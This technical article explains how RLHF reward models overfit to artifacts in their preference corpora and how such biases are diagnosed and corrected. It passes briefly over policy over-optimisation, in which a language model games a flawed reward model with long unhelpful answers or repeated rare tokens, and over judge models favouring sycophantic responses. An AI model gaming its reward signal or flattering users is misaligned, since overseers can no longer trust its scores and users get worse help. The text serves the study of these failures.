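# Reward models that overfit to their training corpus, and what regularisation does about it

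## What a reward model learns, and what it means to overfit to a corpus

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Paying raters to grade every answer the language model produces during training would be too expensive, so the reward model learns from a sample of human choices and then grades answers in the raters' place. The language model is trained on these scores, so it also learns from the reward model's errors.

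Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's request. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, called the policy in this step, generates responses, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

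*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports using about 13,000 prompts with example answers for the first training step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the policy. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of the reward model's prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It does not record why the rater preferred the chosen response.

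A reward model is usually a language model modified to turn its final internal state into a single number, the score, instead of probabilities for the next word. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the score as $r(x,y) = W^\top h(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h$ the vector of activations in the last layer and $W$ a vector of weights.

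### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual training loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of a rater choosing response $y_c$ over response $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

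The margin, $\Delta$, is the chosen score minus the rejected score. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and training lowers the average of this loss over the corpus.

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The margin is 1.5, the model's probability for the rater's actual choice is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$, and the loss is 0.20. If the rater had picked the other response, the margin would be −1.5 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give each response a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Doubling the margin to 3.0 lowers the loss to 0.05. No finite margin makes the loss zero, so training can always reduce it a little by pushing the scores further apart.

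Now add 100 to both scores. The responses have 102.0 and 100.5, the margin is still 1.5, and the loss is still 0.20. In general, for any constant $c(x)$,

$$\big(r(x,y_c) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and that constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Because the loss sets no zero point, the InstructGPT researchers had to choose one. Before training the policy, they shifted all scores so that the example answers written by people averaged 0. The loss also doesn't compare responses to different prompts, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Only the weights that the network shares across prompts connect the two scales.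 *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) accordingly claims that these models approximate the true reward up to an additive constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reward modelling as logistic regression on reward differences, which produces a proxy rather than a measuring instrument.

For the policy the missing zero point does no harm, at least in theory. RLHF normally subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. Lambert derives the policy that is optimal under this trade-off:

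$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Adding $c(x)$ to every score for that prompt multiplies both the last factor and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the change cancels.

### Artifacts

A larger gap in the Bradley-Terry loss is that it doesn't account for why raters chose a response. Any feature that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses lowers the loss, whether or not the raters cared about it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a corpus in which many of the better responses happen to be detailed or polite. A model trained on that corpus may give detail and politeness more weight on all prompts, even those where neither matters. *Rectifying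 Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) and *DynaCF* (2026) both start from this weakness and call what the model learns a shortcut.

An artifact is a feature that goes with the chosen response in one corpus but is not a reason why people prefer it. Length, formatting, tone and the style of the model that wrote the response are commonly suspected artifacts. Counting easily shows whether a feature goes with the chosen response, but it is harder to tell whether the feature is a reason for the preference. For example, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in RLHF, concede that a longer answer may be more informative, in which case raters have good reason to choose it.

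One solution is to hold the legitimate reason for a preference fixed and vary only the suspect feature. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another*, using grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow from about 170 words to about 480 and stay correct. Their test allows a reward model some preference about length, but a difference in wordiness alone should never lift an incorrect answer above a correct one. All five reward models they tested failed to some degree. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised wordy answers, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. "Length bias" can therefore mean a bias towards short answers as well as long ones.

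### What "overfitting" refers to

People who work on reward models use "overfitting" and related terms for at least three different problems, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

A reward model can memorise individual pairs of responses. Ranking nine responses to a prompt produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the model was trained on the same responses repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all pairs from one prompt together in one training step prevented this and improved accuracy on held-out data. According to Lambert, training for one pass over the data remains the most common practice, also to avoid overfitting.

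A reward model can also learn a shortcut, a rule based on an artifact that holds throughout its corpus. This differs from ordinary memorisation because the rule also works on pairs the model wasn't trained on. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tries to remove such rules by reweighting the training pairs. It notes that this is difficult because the surface cues do predict the chosen response within the distribution the data came from.

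Memorised pairs and shortcuts often occur together. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a corpus, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. They measured how far the model had memorised a pair by how much its average probability for the rater's choice rose when the pair was in the training data. In PRISM, a corpus with responses from 21 language models, the identity of the language model that wrote the responses predicted memorisation most strongly among the features they examined. The reward model had learned to associate certain models' writing with being chosen, applied that association to unseen pairs, and memorised pairs that went against it. In the second corpus, the raters' education group was a predictor, but nearly everyone in the relevant group had joined in a separate recruitment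 wave, which seems an unlikely reason for liking an answer. These are statistical associations from a fairly small model, with only five held-out estimates per pair, and Verhoeven and colleagues do not present them as causes.

The third problem is over-optimisation, in which the policy's reward-model score keeps rising while the real quality of its responses stalls or falls. Lambert contrasts this with overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy has improved at the task it was given, which was to obtain high scores, but those scores are an imperfect measure of what people want. His examples include long, confident answers that help nobody and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. The KL penalty exists largely to limit over-optimisation.

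An artifact in the reward model makes it easy for the policy to over-optimise. The policy may also over-optimise if it happens to produce odd text unlike anything raters judged in the preference corpus. That kind of failure can stay hidden until someone trains a policy.

The literature uses "over-optimization" for two different problems. Hong and colleagues use it for a reward model whose accuracy rises on its training data and on similar pairs but stagnates or drops on new prompts or on responses from new models. Verhoeven and colleagues list "reward overoptimization" as another name for a policy exploiting a flawed reward model. It is clearer to call the first problem overfitting and reserve over-optimisation for the second.

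### Why a held-out split misses a shortcut

The standard check for overfitting is to set aside a random sample of the preference pairs before training and measure the model's accuracy on them afterwards. If the model has memorised its training pairs, it will be much less accurate on the held-out pairs. This check doesn't detect a shortcut that relies on an artifact of the corpus, because a random split leaves the same artifact in both sets and so there is no gap in accuracy.

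For example, suppose every prompt in a corpus has a 100-word answer and a 200-word answer, and raters chose the longer one in 70% of pairs. A scorer that only counts words, and so always ranks the longer answer first, is right on 70% of the training pairs and, sampling noise aside, 70% of held-out pairs from the same corpus. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a test set where raters chose the longer answer half the time, and to 30% on one where they chose it in 30% of pairs.

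The table compares this scorer with three others. The first has memorised every training pair and guesses at random on new ones. The second counts words but has also memorised the training pairs in which the shorter answer won. The third judges content and is right 70% of the time, regardless of the answers' lengths.

| Scorer | Training pairs | Held-out pairs, same corpus | Length balanced | Relation reversed |
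|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts words | 70% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Stores training pairs | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Counts words, stores exceptions | 100% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Judges content | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first two tests don't distinguish the word counter from the judge of content. Given what Verhoeven and colleagues found, the scorer that stores exceptions is probably the most realistic row. It is also the most misleading, because an engineer who sees 100% against 70% will diagnose memorisation and stop training earlier, which closes the gap but leaves a word counter.

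The loss is no better a guide than accuracy. If the word counter awards $b$ points per hundred words, the margin is $+b$ in 70% of pairs and $-b$ in the rest. The average loss is lowest where $\sigma(b) = 0.7$, which gives $b = 0.85$ and a loss of 0.61 on both training and held-out pairs. This is lower than the coin toss's loss of 0.69, so training will move towards it. The same scorer has a loss of 0.78 on the length-balanced set and 0.95 on the reversed set, both worse than the coin toss.

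A held-out accuracy of 70% would not look suspicious, because raters disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Real corpora are less lopsided than the toy one. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the chosen answer was the longer one in three datasets: 55.7% in WebGPT (questions with human labels), 59.6% in a set of technical questions labelled by upvotes, and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogues). Their trained reward models were 61.5%, 70% and 80% accurate, respectively. On WebGPT, a 7-billion-parameter network was therefore only about six points more accurate than always picking the longer answer. When they discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers were chosen equally often and then retrained, accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%,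 close to chance, though some of that fall may come from having less data. On the technical questions, the retrained model was still 61.9% accurate with almost no correlation between score and length, so it had learned something besides length. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing the counts does not always remove the reliance on length.

Accuracy below chance, like the 30% in the table, also occurs in practice. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that small rewordings that preserve the meaning or the ranking of responses sometimes reduce strong reward models' accuracy to well below 50%.

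A held-out split that is stricter than a random one can still miss a shortcut if the training and test sets share the feature the shortcut relies on. The InstructGPT researchers split their data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both sets, but the responses in both still came from the same family of models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful preferences, used training pairs from a single generator, whose style the reward model might have learned instead of the content. It therefore evaluated the reward model on 799 separate pairs written by a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

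## Finding the artifacts in a corpus and in the trained model

A random held-out split contains the same artifacts as the training pairs, so an engineer has to look for them directly. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, which are scoring the corpus with one suspect feature alone, scoring responses with the prompt hidden, and comparing pairs by who wrote the responses and who rated them. Editing a single feature and checking whether the trained model's score changes takes more work, but it comes closest to showing causation.

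### Scoring the corpus with one feature

You can check a corpus for artifacts without a reward model. For a feature such as list formatting, you keep only the pairs in which exactly one response has it and count how often raters chose that response. If the share is near 50%, the feature alone doesn't predict the raters' choices.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports this count for 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. They examined five features common in machine-written text: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Raters had picked the response with list structure in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had it, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained it.

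A Bradley-Terry model whose only input is whether a response is structured minimises its loss by giving structured responses a bonus of $\ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64$. For jargon, the bonus is only 0.18. Only pairs in which exactly one response has the feature count towards these shares, which increases the sampling noise. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs remained, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, so the 54.4% for jargon would be at the edge of what chance produces and the 65.5% for structure would be far beyond it.

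The count is more informative if we also record what each prompt asked for. A list is a good answer to a request for a list, so Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label whether each query asked for one. A feature is more likely to be an artifact if answers that have it are preferred when the prompt doesn't call for it. Features can also overlap, since a structured answer may also be longer. Fitting one regression on all the features gives each a weight with the others held constant.

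### Hiding the prompt

Any list of features will miss some artifacts. Scoring responses without their prompts detects many of these at once, because the scores can then depend only on the response. Bharadwaj and colleagues mention "context-free artifacts" as a target of earlier work on robust reward models.

You can test the corpus by training a second model on the same pairs with every prompt removed and measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs. If the ordinary reward model is right on 75% of them and the model without prompts is right on 68%, then 18 of the 25 percentage points above chance can be achieved from the responses alone.

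Researchers can test an existing reward model by replacing each prompt with a blank or unrelated one and counting how many response pairs keep their order. Only the order is worth comparing, because a new prompt can shift both scores by the same arbitrary constant. A blank prompt is unlike anything the model trained on, so retraining gives a clearer answer, though it takes more compute.

High blind accuracy does not prove that the corpus has an artifact, because some responses, such as garbled or abusive text, are bad whatever the prompt. High accuracy is worrying when the quality of a response depends on the prompt. For example, a one-word answer may be right for a yes-or-no question and useless for a request for advice, but a blind scorer has to give it the same score in both cases.

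### Comparing authors and raters

Many corpora record which language model wrote each response. If a few models win most of their comparisons, a reward model can lower its loss by recognising their style. One way to test for this is to compare accuracy on pairs written by different models with accuracy on pairs written by the same model, where authorship can't help. Fein and colleagues found a bias towards model-specific styles even among the five high-quality reward models they tested.

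The same reasoning applies to raters. If accuracy on one group of raters falls sharply when the training set contains none of them, the reward model had learned something particular to that group. This might be a real difference in taste or an effect of how the researchers recruited the group.

### Counterfactual memorisation

To measure what a reward model has memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues compared training runs that included a pair with runs that held it out. They call the measure counterfactual memorisation. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice, it is the difference between the two averages of $p$:

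$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{in training}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{held out}\,]$$

If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.40, memorisation is 0.55. The model orders the pair correctly after training on it and tends to order it incorrectly otherwise. But the difference alone doesn't show whether the model orders a pair correctly. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.93 has a memorisation of 0.02, and so does a pair with 0.30 and 0.28, which the model gets wrong even after training on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analysed both averages as well as the difference.

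They used two corpora in which people rated responses within their own conversations. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users. On the first turn of a conversation, each user compared up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models, and the winning model wrote the responses on all later turns. Community Alignment supplied 137,000 English pairs from about 770 users. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote every response in it, so a reward model can't predict those ratings by recognising which model wrote a response.

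For each corpus, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times, holding out whole users instead of single pairs so that the model couldn't infer a held-out choice from the same user's other choices. They automatically labelled each response for 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and refusal, and trained a small network to predict the three quantities from these features and the corpora's own records. The network explained 39% of the variance in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

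The reward models memorised pairs in which the user had a strong preference. PRISM users scored each response from 1 to 100, and the wider the gap between two scores, the better the reward model did on that pair after training on it. On held-out pairs, the gap made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would handle clear-cut cases by general rules and memorise the close ones. They suggest that the Bradley-Terry loss encourages this, because widening the margin between the two rewards on a clear-cut pair is a safe way to lower the loss.

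The training loss may partly explain this result on PRISM, because it included a term for the gap between the user's scores. The Llama 2 paper used the same method and reported that it helps on clearly separable pairs and hurts on similar ones. The Community Alignment runs are better evidence because they showed the same pattern without that term, although the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from prompts that several users had answered.

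**Authorship and recruitment.** In PRISM, the identity of the response model predicted memorisation nearly twice as strongly as the gap in user scores did. Users did prefer certain models, so the shortcut had some basis, but the reward models' scores followed model identity more closely than the users' scores did. Verhoeven and colleagues ranked the 21 models by the average score of their chosen responses and again by the average score of their rejected ones. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.69 for the users' scores and 0.80 for the reward models'. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of model pairs for users and 90% for reward models.

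When a usually weaker model gave the better answer, the reward models did substantially worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on training pairs. Measuring how much this lowers accuracy on responses from new models requires a separate test set, such as one split four ways by whether the prompt and the response model are new or old.

In Community Alignment, the reward models performed poorly on held-out users whose education stopped at secondary school, almost all of whom came from a separate recruitment wave. The researchers found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. The reward models had no access to the users' records, so they must have picked up the trait from the prompts and choices.

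On held-out pairs, the reward models favoured responses that were longer, more complex or compliant with the request. They relied on these features less on training pairs because they had memorised the cases where a short answer or a refusal was preferred. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised region contained brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. An engineer who looks only at training pairs would therefore underestimate the length bias.

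The study has several limits. It used only five held-out runs per pair, which may be one reason the features explained so little of the variance. The researchers trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, here about 2% of the total. Earlier work mostly finds that LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning. But they also trained for three passes over the data to bring memorisation out, although held-out accuracy peaked after one (65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, falling to 63% and 69%). These two choices shift the estimates in opposite directions. Every run also included a penalty that centres the scores, so the results don't describe the plain Bradley-Terry loss. A smaller repetition with a 3-billion-parameter model on PRISM gave closely correlated results, with slightly more memorisation. The researchers didn't edit the data or the model's internal states,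 so the findings remain associations.

Few teams will train a reward model 25 times for a diagnosis. Training it five times, leaving out a different fifth of the users each time, would take less compute. Each pair is then held out of only one run, which is too noisy to judge single pairs, but averages over thousands of pairs by author, rater group or length could still show where the gap between training and held-out results is large.

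### Editing one feature

Existing responses differ in many ways at once, so counts and regressions cannot fully separate a feature from others that occur with it. Changing only that feature in a response and comparing the reward model's scores for the two versions separates them better.

The edit can introduce its own artifact. If a language model rewrites a response to add jargon, the new version also contains that model's typical phrasing. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each response twice, first to strengthen the feature and then to remove it again. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so both versions contained GPT-4o's phrasing.

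They made 100 such pairs for each of their five features and scored them with four reward models trained on Skywork. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then computed skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. Skew is hard to interpret without the human judgements, because people may like the feature too.

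The reward models were far more miscalibrated on jargon than on list structure, even though they preferred list structure more often. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only about 13%. They chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, which looks neutral until it is compared with people's 20.9%, and miscalibration exceeded 50%. An engineer who had only counted features in the corpus would have targeted lists (65.5%) and probably ignored jargon (54.4%).

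Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The amount of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models' choices.

As a baseline, suppose a reward model prefers the edited version in a share $s$ of pairs, people prefer it in a share $h$, and the two choices are independent. They will then disagree in $s(1-h) + (1-s)h$ of pairs. For jargon, with $s = 0.475$ and $h = 0.209$, this gives 48.5%. The actual disagreement rate was above 50%, so the reward models agreed with people no more often than independent choices would have.

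The human judgments have weaknesses as well. To add jargon, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to write for a technically proficient audience, but the raters were recruited online in the United States and the United Kingdom. Specialists might have liked the jargon better. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, knowing what they were testing, because the questions needed expertise. Agreement among the raters was lowest for length, at 72%.

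Replacing the human judges with a language model to save money would be risky, because any bias the model shares with the reward model would go unnoticed. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the pairs, these models preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Training on edited pairs

Edited pairs can also be used as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes adding examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models.

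Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. The average conceals large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
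| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models had not favoured the feature more than people did, so pushing them away from it was an overcorrection. Comparing the skew with human choices before applying the remedy would help avoid this.

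Even the clear improvements may come from reward models learning to penalise the added feature everywhere, rather than judging better when it is appropriate, because in the new pairs it always belongs to the rejected response. In a run that combined length, jargon and vagueness, skew on jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%. If the models had only picked jargon less often, without judging its use any better, miscalibration would have fallen by about 14 points according to the baseline formula. The measured fall was 15.1 points. For length, the formula gives a fall of about 5 points, and the measured fall was 3.6. A scorer that always rejected jargon would disagree with people in only 20.9% of these pairs, fewer than the fine-tuned models, but it would be useless for a specialist's question.

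### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All of these feature checks depend on someone thinking of the right feature. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose candidate biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. They report that this evolutionary search worked better than drawing one large batch of candidates and keeping the best.

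Finding redundant spacing shows the method is useful, because few engineers would have thought to check for it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took a related approach with another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. It generated explanations for the model's scores on 50 response pairs, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and identified six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. Fine-tuning against the biases it found improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy.

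This kind of search produces candidate artifacts, each of which still needs an edit test and a comparison with human judgement. If a search finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret unless the same method has also found an artifact deliberately planted in the corpus. Finding a bias in the trained model also does not show where the bias came from.

### Biases that come from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model and inherits that model's biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For a prompt requesting the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models and 27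 similar, positively framed prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negatively framed prompts, such as requests for the worst thing ever. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43).

The researchers found the same split in the base models, before any reward training. One of their methods reverses the formula for the optimal policy. If training with a reward turns model $\pi_1$ into model $\pi_2$, the reward must have been

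$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

so any two language models define an implicit reward that would turn one into the other. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, and with extra weight on words that the models would actually use, "Freedom" came out on top and "Love" at the bottom, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models they compared.

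To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. A second preference dataset gave similar results, and the gap shrank with more data. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. With Qwen, a third family of base models, a gap remained even at that size. These experiments used small models and mostly one-word answers, so they show that reward models inherit differences from their base models but give weaker evidence of how strongly this affects the scoring of full responses.

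The design of these experiments suggests how to separate an inherited bias from one learned in the corpus. Vary the base model and the corpus one at a time and measure the same bias with the same edited pairs:

| Comparison | If the bias changes | If the bias stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same corpus, new base model | The base model contributes to it | The corpus is the likely source, unless the base models share the bias |
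| Same base model, new corpus | The corpus contributes to it | The base model is the likely source, unless the corpora share the artifact |

Both comparisons are necessary because neither is conclusive when the bias stays the same. Examining checkpoints saved during training takes less work and can also suggest where the bias came from. An inherited bias should be present early and may fade, as it did in the Llama and Gemma runs, whereas a bias learned from the corpus should grow.

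*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open reward model before and after training on a corpus of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each version, the study regressed the scores on 19 features labelled by GPT-4, with a separate constant for each prompt, as the Bradley-Terry loss requires. The weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so the model learned that preference from the new corpus. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so training weakened an existing preference that one might otherwise have attributed to the corpus. The earlier version had already been trained on three other preference datasets, so the preference for eloquence could have come from those or from the base model.

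The right fix for a bias depends on its source. Rebalancing or editing the corpus addresses a bias learned from it, but a bias inherited from the base model may call for many more preference pairs or a different base model. The source is sometimes unclear. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the response lengths in RLCD and retrained the reward model, the correlation between score and length barely fell. The preference for length may have come from the base model, or the reward model may have learned to favour other features of the longer responses. Retraining from a different base model on the balanced corpus would help distinguish these explanations.

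## Testing on new prompts and on responses from new models

A test set can expose artifacts nobody thought to check for, as long as it doesn't contain them. Many artifacts come from the language models that wrote the training responses, so it makes sense to test a reward model on responses from other language models, as well as on new prompts. If both change at once, an engineer can't tell which change lowered the accuracy, so Hong and colleagues varied them separately.

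### Building the four test sets

The researchers started from UltraFeedback, a corpus of roughly 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of 17 language models, ranging from GPT-4 down to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. They then had four newer models answer the same prompts: Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Mistral-Instruct-v0.2. They avoided Llama and Qwen models because they were building their reward models on those families, and because much of the original pool descends from Llama 2.

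All the labels came from ArmoRM, a public reward model that stood in for human judgement (the gold reward model). For 51,200 of the prompts, the researchers drew two of the four original responses at random and used them as the training pair. Everything else went into four test sets:

| Test set | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | The 51,200 training prompts | The two original responses left over |
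| Prompt-disjoint | 12,800 other prompts | All four original responses |
| Response-disjoint | The 51,200 training prompts | Four responses from the new models |
| Mutual-disjoint | The 12,800 other prompts | Four responses from the new models |

A reward model that orders its training pairs correctly but does badly in-domain has memorised particular responses. If it does well in-domain but worse on the prompt-disjoint set, it has learned what good answers to the training prompts look like. A drop from in-domain to response-disjoint accuracy suggests that it relies on something about the familiar response models, such as their phrasing or how often their responses are preferred. If accuracy falls by much more than the sum of these two drops on the mutual-disjoint set, where both the prompts and the response models are new, the reward model can handle either change alone but not both together.

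Teams that set aside a random sample of prompts before training, the usual held-out split, have built a prompt-disjoint set.

### Converting Kendall's tau into pair accuracy

Hong and colleagues report plain accuracy in-domain, where each prompt has a single pair. For the other three sets they report Kendall's tau between the reward model's ranking of four responses and ArmoRM's. Four responses make six pairs. If the two rankings agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then

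$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}, \qquad \text{share of pairs ordered alike} = \frac{C}{C+D} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Agreement on five of the six pairs gives a tau of 0.67 and a pair accuracy of 83%. The conversion also works for a tau averaged over many prompts if there are almost no ties, which is reasonable to assume for scores with many decimal places. The converted figures are comparable with in-domain accuracy because the leftover pair is a random pair from the same four responses.

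Stating a change in tau as a percentage can make it look larger than it is. For the reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B, tau was 0.705 on the prompt-disjoint set and 0.587 on the mutual-disjoint set, a relative fall of about 17%. This corresponds to a fall in pair accuracy from 85.3% to 79.4%, or about six points. The share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 14.8% to 20.7%, a relative increase of 40%.

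### What the plain Bradley-Terry models did

These are the results for four reward models trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with tau converted to pair accuracy:

| Base model | In-domain | Prompt-disjoint | Response-disjoint | Mutual-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
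| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

New prompts lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on average, and one reward model did slightly better on them. On the training prompts, responses from new models lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 6.1 points, averaging 5.3. The two losses are close to additive. When both the prompts and the response models were new (the mutual-disjoint setting), accuracy was never much more than half a point from what adding the separate drops would predict.

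Sampling error is too small to explain the larger falls. At 84% accuracy, 12,800 prompts with one pair each would give a standard error of about 0.3 points, and using six pairs per prompt makes it smaller. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, because Hong and colleagues trained with four random seeds but report only one figure per cell and no spread. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore weak evidence.

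On new prompts with responses from familiar models, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.3 points higher than the Llama model of the same size. When the responses also came from new models, it scored 1.1 points lower. An engineer choosing between them on the usual held-out split, which tests only new prompts, would have picked the one that did worse on responses from new models.

### Are the new responses just harder to rank?

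The simplest explanation for the results in the table is that the reward models had learned the styles of the 17 original models, which no longer helped them on the new ones. The new responses may also be harder to rank. The original pool produces pairs such as GPT-4 against Pythia-12B, which almost any judge could order, whereas the four new models are all fairly small and instruction-tuned, so their answers may be closer in quality.

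A modest change in the quality gaps would be enough to produce a fall of this size. Suppose every pair in a test set has the same quality gap and the reward model's errors are normally distributed. If the model orders 84% of pairs correctly, shrinking the gap by a little over a fifth lowers its accuracy to 78%, even though its errors are no larger.

The natural control is a second reward model trained on the new models' responses. The response-disjoint set already contains four of these responses for each of the 51,200 training prompts. One could label two of the four for each prompt with ArmoRM, train a Qwen2.5-3B reward model on these pairs with the same settings, and test it on the mutual-disjoint set, where the original reward model was 79.4% accurate. If the control reached 85%, unfamiliar response models would account for the whole fall in accuracy. If it also reached only 79%, the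 fall would be due to the new pairs being harder.

The control has its own weakness, since it sees responses from only four models and could learn their usual order. A baseline could ignore the text and rank each response by the average ArmoRM score, in the training data, of the model that wrote it. The baseline's accuracy would show how much this weakness matters. The same test would be informative for the original 17 models.

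A check that needs no extra training is to match pairs from the old and new response models on the size of ArmoRM's margin and compare accuracy within each matched group. This assumes that a given margin means the same thing for both sets of responses.

The difficulty of the pairs can't fully explain the reversal between the two 3-billion-parameter models, because both models ranked the same pairs. Comparing reward models on one test set is therefore safer than comparing one reward model across two test sets.

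### An earlier study that kept the same pairs

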